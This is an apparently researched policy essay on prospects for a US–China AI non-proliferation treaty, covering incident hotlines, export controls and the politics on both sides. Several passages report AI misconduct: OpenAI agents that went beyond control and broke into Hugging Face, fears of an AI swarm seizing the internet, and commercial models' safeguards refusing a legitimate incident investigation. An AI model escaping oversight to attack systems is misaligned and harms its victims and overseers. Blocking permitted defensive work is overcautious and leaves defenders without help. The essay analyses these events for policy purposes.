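AI could also start a conflict between two countries that neither wants. A defensive AI system in one country might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns of this in a proposal described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, and recommends a military hotline for AI incidents. In a second proposal described in the article, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua (2026) also warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China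 and the U.S.* that governments may mistake technical failures for hostile acts. Chan points out that a third party could cause the confusion deliberately by making its attack look as if it came from the other country.

No publicly known AI accident has yet caused a crisis between the two governments, but the Hugging Face break-in shows how long it can take to find out who is responsible. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the break-in ended, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was or which model it used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials.

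If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called Washington on 16 July, American officials would have said truthfully that they knew nothing about it. Beijing would have had little reason to believe them, especially if its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in the logs, as Hugging Face's did. A government can share only what it knows over a hotline, so the hotline would work much better if each country also required its AI companies to report such incidents quickly to their own government.

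People also blame AI attacks for outages with other causes. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control, and many suspected AI. According to TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*, companies and agencies seem to have caused them by rushing out security updates.

China might not answer a hotline call during a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A hotline, or the incident channel of September 2026, is therefore likely to help more in the days after an incident than in the first minutes. For the first minutes, the two sides need rules agreed in advance, such as Sisson's. Jiang adds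 that they would have to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy.

### The reaction to Mythos

American interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times report from May 2026, describes an earlier attempt in 2024, when a large American delegation went to Switzerland with high hopes. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

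Mythos changed this within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was alarmed after meeting the leaders of the largest American banks about their vulnerabilities, and he advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted to discuss such a channel. The official's quoted remarks do not mention Mythos, so the evidence linking it to the proposed channel comes from the officials who spoke to the newspaper and from Sullivan, who was no longer in government.

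There is even less evidence of alarm in Beijing, because the article quotes no Chinese official. Sullivan believes that China's sense of urgency has grown. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks in Switzerland, says that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some Chinese lab leaders have said they may never catch up. But this is despair at falling behind rather than fear of a shared danger, and it could just as easily lead China to spend more on catching up.

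Mythos made Washington more willing to talk, but hardly more willing to restrict anything. When the AI industry objected to government reviews, the White House assured it that they would be voluntary. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Interest in talks also predated Mythos. Zheng's essay replying to Chan recalls that Trump and Xi had already called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan in 2025. Mythos may therefore have sped up a change that had already begun, much as China's first nuclear test did.

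The two governments also took five months after the announcement of Mythos to agree on an incident channel, and by then the open-weight GLM-5.3 was out. If the next alarming model leads to negotiations at the same speed, they will come too late to keep its abilities from spreading, though they might still prepare rules for its successors.

### Whether better defence would be enough

A country can improve its cyber defences without any other country's agreement, and doing so may be cheaper than a treaty. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers the NCSC observed were trying weak passwords and exploiting long-neglected weaknesses much faster than before, not using new vulnerabilities. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still depend on known flaws, weak credentials or tricking people, so good security practice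 would stop most of them. The British government is spending £60 million on the first phase of an automated national defence system and £70 million on a centre for finding vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at almost $20 billion a year. Even a modest reduction in that cost would repay the two programmes many times over.

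Restricting open models could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its break-in with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. A treaty could allow older open models such as GLM-5.2 and restrict only more capable ones, but defenders without access to the strongest closed models would then have to rely on the older ones.

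Better defence looks like the better investment against the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, but it is less convincing against threats that may come next. OpenAI's agents found and used several previously unknown flaws, and fixing known flaws does not stop an attacker who can do that. Defending against a new pathogen is slower and much more expensive than simple cyber defences such as changing a password. The case for non-proliferation therefore rests mostly on biological threats and on models stronger than those criminals use today.

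### Blaming the other side's models

Washington and Beijing may each conclude that the danger comes from the other. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex to break into several government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China's embassy denied the accusation and called for new international rules on cybersecurity in the same statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

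The public evidence does not settle who was responsible. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI's alert did not connect Artex to these breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft has seen a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organisations, but that does not show the same group broke into the agencies. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that a Chinese engineer originally released Artex for defence. Its origin makes it easy for Americans to think of it as a Chinese weapon, although anyone can download it.

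Beijing can point instead to American companies, which built Mythos and lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An earlier spying campaign also relied on an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude Code model against about 30 organisations, and that the model had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that Anthropic was highly confident the Chinese government was behind the campaign, and that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "unfounded speculation". American officials can read the case as proof of Chinese aggression, but it also lets Chinese officials argue that American safeguards do not work.

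Spying need not rule out a non-proliferation treaty. Both states would keep their tools, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while their missiles were aimed at each other. Trump took the December reports calmly, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Blame does more damage, because it can lead each side to propose terms that demand the concession the other least wants to make. Washington will ask Beijing to stop publishing open-weight models if it thinks those are the problem, and Beijing will ask Washington to slow down American laboratories if it thinks their recklessness is to blame.

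## What the United States would gain and what it would give up

What the United States would gain and lose from a treaty depends mainly on what the treaty restricts. An agreement to keep dangerous models from third parties would cost American companies some sales and stop them from publishing certain models. Limits on American development would also endanger the country's lead in AI, which President Trump has promised to keep. Most American critics are objecting to limits of this second kind, although they often write as if every AI treaty would contain them.

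### The case for a treaty

The best American reason for a treaty is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, criminals and hostile states. Washington cannot do this alone, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. Brundage and Werner (2025) note in *America First Meets Safety First* that as the United States and China advance, others can reproduce their systems more easily. A promise not to publish such models would require less trust than most arms-control promises, because everyone would notice a violation at once, though a secret transfer to a friendly government would be harder to spot.

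A treaty could also let American companies slow down without losing the lead to a Chinese rival. The best-known argument for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage only because they were not more capable. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

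Amodei proposes three steps, without asking companies to stop training models. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, a step Anthropic adopted immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

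The last step matters because Amodei wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which the essay suggests would greatly reduce the risk. Most public estimates put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind, so American companies could hardly slow down for a year on their own and stay ahead. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by keeping chips from China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls for Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

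The claim that a treaty would lock in the American lead is much weaker. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should press for a mutual one instead. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that a country that expects a large lead to become a lasting advantage also has little reason to accept monitoring, because monitoring would warn its rival and so weaken that advantage. So Washington doesn't need a treaty to protect its lead if that lead is going to last, and Beijing has no reason to freeze it if it isn't. A treaty could instead preserve the two countries' joint lead over everyone else, as the NPT did for the nuclear powers.

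### Trump and the American lead

Trump refuses to slow down because the United States is ahead. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "we can put guardrails", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026).

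Trump took the same position into the Washington summit later that month. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). When the summit ended, he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would rather not open American AI to China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His reluctance to open American AI to China is a problem for any treaty with inspections, since inspectors would need some access to it.

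In November he sounded more cautious. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called the technology almost completely good but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", according to VOA. He also said he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. Neither remark commits him to anything. But he has ruled out limits on American development much more firmly than he has ruled out keeping dangerous models from other countries and groups.

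Trump puts the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". That is well above the public estimates, though he may be counting models that companies have not released. If he is right, his argument against slowing down is weaker, because a country a year ahead can slow down for a few months and still be ahead. His argument is stronger if the lead is short, but that is also when American companies would most need China to slow down with them.

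Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposes a moratorium, saying that "China will overlap us". This is a good objection to a moratorium in the United States alone, but it would not apply to a treaty that bound both countries, provided China complied.

### Whether China would cheat

Some American sceptics are sure that China would not comply with a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, claim that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and that inspectors would have little to count, because the same model can draft both a legal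 brief and a phishing campaign.

Dodge and Hochberg infer Chinese intentions from China's conduct under trade agreements, which they compare with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. None of this is direct evidence about AI, and the Soviet record is more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after it joined the 1972 convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Yet it mostly kept its promise not to spread nuclear weapons, because doing so served its own interests, and it even told the United States about South Africa's nuclear test site. This record is a reason to distrust an unverified cap on Chinese AI development, but a weaker reason to distrust an agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

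Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States act alone to deny China technology, but their own examples show serious evasion of such controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If Chinese buyers already evade rules their government never accepted, the United States has more reason to want inspections, and it could get inspectors into Chinese data centres only by agreement.

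The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave more moderate advice two weeks before the September summit. Its brief *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) recommends judging the summit by whether China keeps its existing promises. It also advises officials to stay sceptical of AI guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify, and to reject any deal that weakens chip controls. As evidence, it cites the purchases China agreed to in May. Soybean buying had only recently picked up, and a Boeing deal was reportedly falling apart because China feared depending on American support that Washington could later cut off.

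Slow soybean purchases are a fair reason for caution. The Boeing case looks more like distrust than bad faith, and Chinese negotiators would bring the same distrust to an AI treaty. Harding's advice allows for a treaty that both sides can verify, though Dodge and Hochberg think such a treaty is almost impossible.

### The commercial cost

AI investment is a large part of Trump's economic case. An administration official told Smith (*Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, 2025) that the president became more interested in AI when he saw how much money the companies could raise and spend. Many in the administration credit AI with nearly all of the country's growth. AP reports that shares slipped when Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, because investors expected lower demand for chips and data centres. Trump again presents restraint as a benefit to China.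 After a meeting with AI executives, he said that Xi "will take every data center that we don't want" (Yadav, *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*).

These losses would come from slowing development. Under a non-proliferation treaty, the United States would give up much less, and some American companies would profit. Chinese developers give away models that compete with products American companies sell, and Dodge and Hochberg regard this as a deliberate attempt to damage those companies' business. If Beijing agreed to stop publishing its strongest models, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less cheap competition. American businesses that build on free Chinese models would lose out, as would American developers that publish their own models.

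### Export controls as non-proliferation without a treaty

The United States already practises a kind of non-proliferation by itself. It decides which countries may buy the chips that frontier models need, and no foreign government has to sign anything. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. (Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it benefits from the controls it recommends.)

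Washington lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. Bessent said in November that he expected no change in this policy, and that there had been a "paucity" of orders because China is developing competing chips, Mint reports.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres there began renting out chips that Chinese companies could not buy.

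A Commerce Department rule issued on 19 November closes this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, whereas a frontier developer needs thousands. The same restriction applies to access by companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for some American companies.

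The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre needs a licence to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by hiring somebody else to do the training.

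The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed. Bessent had also publicly held Commerce responsible for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company tied to an executive under investigation for possible chip smuggling.

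The same rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule restricted models as well as chips. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with approval likely for about 20 friendly countries. The stated aim was to keep advanced models from malicious actors, which is also the aim of a non-proliferation treaty.

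Chip controls make a deal less urgent for Washington, because they slow China down without any American concession. But they only postpone Chinese progress, as Brundage and Werner argue, and estimates differ on how long. Harding quotes an estimate that China's AI industry will stop being short of computing power in 24 to 36 months. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates of five to ten years for the half-life of the American and allied advantage in chips and related technology, and think ten years is achievable with strict enforcement. Controls also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained, so they are a poor substitute for a treaty against releasing open weights.

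The controls also give Washington something to trade. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead partly because it would increase American leverage in international negotiations. But Washington would have to be willing to use that leverage, and both Amodei and Harding want to keep the controls whatever China offers. Weak demand for the H200 suggests that Beijing would not concede much for more chips of that quality. The United States would probably have to offer newer chips or the tools to make them, and China will concede less for either as its own industry catches up.

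### The Moonshot accusation

In July 2026 the White House accused a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of getting round American restrictions on both models and chips. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, as AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports. The day before, Bessent had threatened sanctions and said that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

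The accusation about distillation may be overstated. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time passed between the two launches. But Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using fake accounts to query its Claude models in over 3.4 million exchanges. China's foreign ministry responded that Chinese AI came from self-reliance and objected to "politicizing" technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Chinese AI Company Accused of Stealing Data from American Company*.

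The conservative Western Journal reports that the administration had held back from sanctions for fear of stifling innovation, but took a harder line on Chinese AI companies after K3. Hamit warned that the dispute could add to tension before the September summit. The summit still took place and produced the incident channel, despite the damage to trust.

The Moonshot affair probably did more harm to the prospects of a treaty. Moonshot had broken no promise by the Chinese state, but under a treaty Beijing would have to police companies like it, and sceptics can now point to a case in which it did not. The affair also mixed commercial and security complaints. Bessent objected to K3 as stolen property, whereas a treaty would have to treat it as too dangerous to publish. If Washington makes both complaints at once, Beijing can easily conclude that Americans want to restrict open-weight models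 to protect Anthropic's sales. The November rule on remote access at least deals with the Thai servers without Chinese help.

### Companies, Congress and voters

The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Amodei's főcompetitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown, and that Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Altman said that companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

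The administration's allies questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told them to slow down if they wished and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of seeking rules that would handicap newer rivals. Trump called the whole thing a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. His objection conflicts with Sacks's, since rules that would bankrupt the companies wouldn't protect them from rivals.

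Sacks is right that any company may slow down by itself, but that would not stop its rivals from carrying on. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf agrees that competition makes the dangers worse, but does not want the industry to police itself.

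Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. She is unlikely to succeed soon, because Congress is divided and Johnson opposes even a moratorium. But opposition to AI crosses party lines. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes how advocates of AI safety allied with people angry about data centres, which put the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the same side.

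Most Americans also think AI is developing "too fast". In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in early October 2026, 64% of adults gave that answer, while 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow". *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports majorities for "too fast" in every party and age group. But the question was not about China. People may want slower progress because they worry about their jobs or nearby data centres, and still oppose a deal that they think favours Beijing.

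### A treaty or an executive agreement

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always block one. The Senate approved the NPT by 83 votes to 15 in 1969. Thirty years later it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect cheating. Senators would have the same doubt about a cap on AI training, and Dodge and Hochberg have already made the argument that opponents would use.

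An executive agreement needs only the president's signature, which makes it suitable for a hotline or a notification rule. But the next president can drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama had never sent to the Senate as a treaty.

A president may not be able to agree to limits on AI development alone. A 1961 law bars the executive from committing the country to reduce or limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. It is unclear whether frontier AI counts as an armament. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. This may be the most realistic route for an AI agreement with real obligations.

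In any case, Congress would probably have to pass a new law to stop American companies from publishing dangerous models before a president could promise Beijing that they won't. The Biden rule used export law to restrict closed weights, but export rules generally exempt published information, including open weights.

Trump might be better placed than most presidents to get those votes, because the Republicans most likely to oppose a deal with China are the ones he influences most. Brundage and Werner thought in 2025 that his liking for bilateral deals made an agreement more plausible than many people expected. But he would first have to stop telling those Republicans that only China gains when the United States restricts AI.

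## What China would gain and what it would give up

Trump says restraint would benefit China, but Chinese state media describe American calls for restraint as a way to hold China back. When Amodei and other American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Yet in the same week the Global Times argued, in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, for putting both countries under "one common safety framework", so its objection was to rules that Americans write without China.

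### Chips and equal rank

China is spending heavily to compete in AI with far less computing power than the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A cap on the size of training runs would reduce the benefit of the extra American chips. It would also shift the competition towards applying AI, where many Chinese economists think their country is stronger. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said that China's advantage "was never about building the largest model" and lay partly in having more factories and more uses for AI (Asia Times, 2026).

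Some Chinese experts favour a slowdown. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right than to rush. Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of a pause, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*. But government policy favours faster development. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state research academy, repeats Xi's instruction that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. China's leaders would find a cap attractive only if they concluded that they could not win by building more, and they have given no sign of that.

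A treaty would also give China formal recognition as an equal. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), said that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer competitor in AI for the first time. It cited Bessent's remark that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". This is a generous reading, since Bessent also said that China was substantially behind and that the United States could hold talks because it was in the lead. Still, it suggests that Beijing places some value on recognition, which Washington could grant while giving up little.

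However, recognition through a two-power treaty would be in tension with China's official position. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and rules based on broad consensus rather than the wishes of a few countries.

Relief from chip restrictions is the most concrete thing China could gain. The Fudan researchers call the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, Chinese officials reportedly made relief a condition for discussing AI safety.

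Beijing is selective about what relief from US chip controls it will accept. In May, Washington reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month. Under the American rules, part of the sale price would go to the US government, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese side worry about tampering. According to the Fudan researchers, Beijing's view is that accepting these terms could amount to recognising American authority over the supply chain. China can be selective because Chinese-made AI chips already accounted for more than 41% of shipments to its own market in 2025. It wants a supply that Washington cannot cut off, which an American president would struggle to guarantee beyond their own term.

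### Uncontrolled AI and party rule

Xi gave his fullest public account of AI's dangers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for constant work to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

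In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such dangers alone. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

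The Chinese Communist Party censors chatbots to protect its rule, which gives it an additional reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls. But the dangers that China's security officials describe in detail mostly involve foreigners using AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that adversaries could use it to threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security". His examples include deepfakes, armies of social media bots and better tools for foreign spies, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. CNA reports that Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and a cyber model from OpenAI as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

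A non-proliferation treaty would let the United States keep all these tools. To be safe from them, Beijing would need limits on what the United States builds, or at least on how it uses AI against China. Fear for party rule therefore gives Beijing a reason to seek mutual limits, which Trump has rejected.

### Second place and foreign inspectors

Chinese laboratories do not think they have built anything like a nuclear weapon yet, and they do not intend to slow down while the Americans improve their AI, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). If China's leaders expect to catch up with the United States in a few years, they would give up a great deal by agreeing to a freeze. But if they expect to fall further behind, as the Chinese lab leaders discouraged by Mythos seem to, a freeze might be the best deal they will get.

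Public comment in China mostly takes the optimistic view. The Fudan researchers stress how narrow the gap in benchmark scores has become. A Global Times commentary in July, quoted by Asia Times, said models from Zhipu and Moonshot were "going toe-to-toe" with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, suspects Washington wants global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. None of this is an argument against an agreement that lets both countries keep developing AI and restricts only what they pass on.

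Accepting inspection would be a concession for China under either kind of treaty. Unlike Anthropic, Beijing has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. It relies instead on developers' legal duties, state standards, security assessments and outside testing. Some people in China fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets.

Inspections that count chips could also cause legal trouble for Chinese firms. Asia Times reports that they have imported Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies, so an honest inventory of a data centre might give American prosecutors evidence. Washington would also learn from it how far Huawei's chips have replaced Nvidia's, and so how much damage export controls still do. A treaty could offer an amnesty for chips already in China, though the US administration that accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted servers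 would find that hard to defend at home.

### The champion of open models

China presents itself as the country that shares AI with everyone else. In Shanghai, Xi urged the world to "encourage open source" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Two days before the speech, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) called open-source AI the common wealth of humanity and said that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had made AI much cheaper for developing countries.

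Sharing open models also brings China influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap open models.

If China joined the United States in withholding strong models, it would be doing what its officials condemn. Qing Yuan criticizes countries for bypassing the UN to form small clubs, and cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models. Governments that signed up in Shanghai could fairly ask why China had joined such a club.

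The practical loss would be smaller than the embarrassment. Training courses and weather warnings don't require publishing a frontier model's weights, and China could go on releasing weaker models. It could offer its strongest models as a service on its own servers, as American companies do, but its partners would then need Beijing's permission to use them.

### Why Beijing might stop publishing weights

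In July 2026, shortly after Xi's speech, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to the most capable Chinese models. The draft export controls on AI models followed in the autumn. Curbing foreign access to an open-weight model effectively means banning its publication.

Companies have their own reasons to accept such a ban. Schaefer notes that training costs keep rising, which makes companies more tempted to charge for their models than to give them away. They also have more to lose by publishing better models. When Chinese models were weak, developers won users by publishing them and gave away little of value, but a model close to the frontier gives foreign rivals something worth copying.

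It also gives criminals useful tools, which they can use against Chinese targets as easily as American ones. Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 criminals mass-produced fake content with open-source tools, and that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. In April, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin and foreign colleagues signed a warning in London about attackers outside government. According to Tsinghua University's account of the meeting, the signatories expect groups with limited skills to acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

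These dangers give Beijing a reason to want other countries to hold back as well. If China alone stopped publishing its models, it would lose users to any foreign company that kept publishing, and attackers would switch to that company's models. A treaty would spread the burden across countries. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The Fudan researchers describe Bessent's aim of keeping models from such groups as a narrative that both governments can accept.

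Arcesati cautions that the discussion of export controls may reflect fear of leaking know-how more than fear of dangerous AI. A government worried about know-how would keep its best models from competitors but might still supply friendly countries, which a non-proliferation treaty would forbid. Schaefer does not expect China to abandon open source soon, but she predicts more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. These measures could be the start of a non-proliferation policy, even if Beijing did not describe them that way.

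### How China came to join the NPT

China has already moved once from opposing non-proliferation to joining it, in the case of nuclear weapons. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb, but it withdrew the offer two years later and then called its experts home. China denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud, and a year later it presented its first nuclear test as a blow against the superpowers' nuclear monopoly. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, the Chinese press called that a fraud too.

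The treaty still allowed China to join whenever it liked and keep its arsenal, because the treaty recognises any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China stayed out for more than 20 years and, by most accounts, gave Pakistan a weapon design in the early 1980s.

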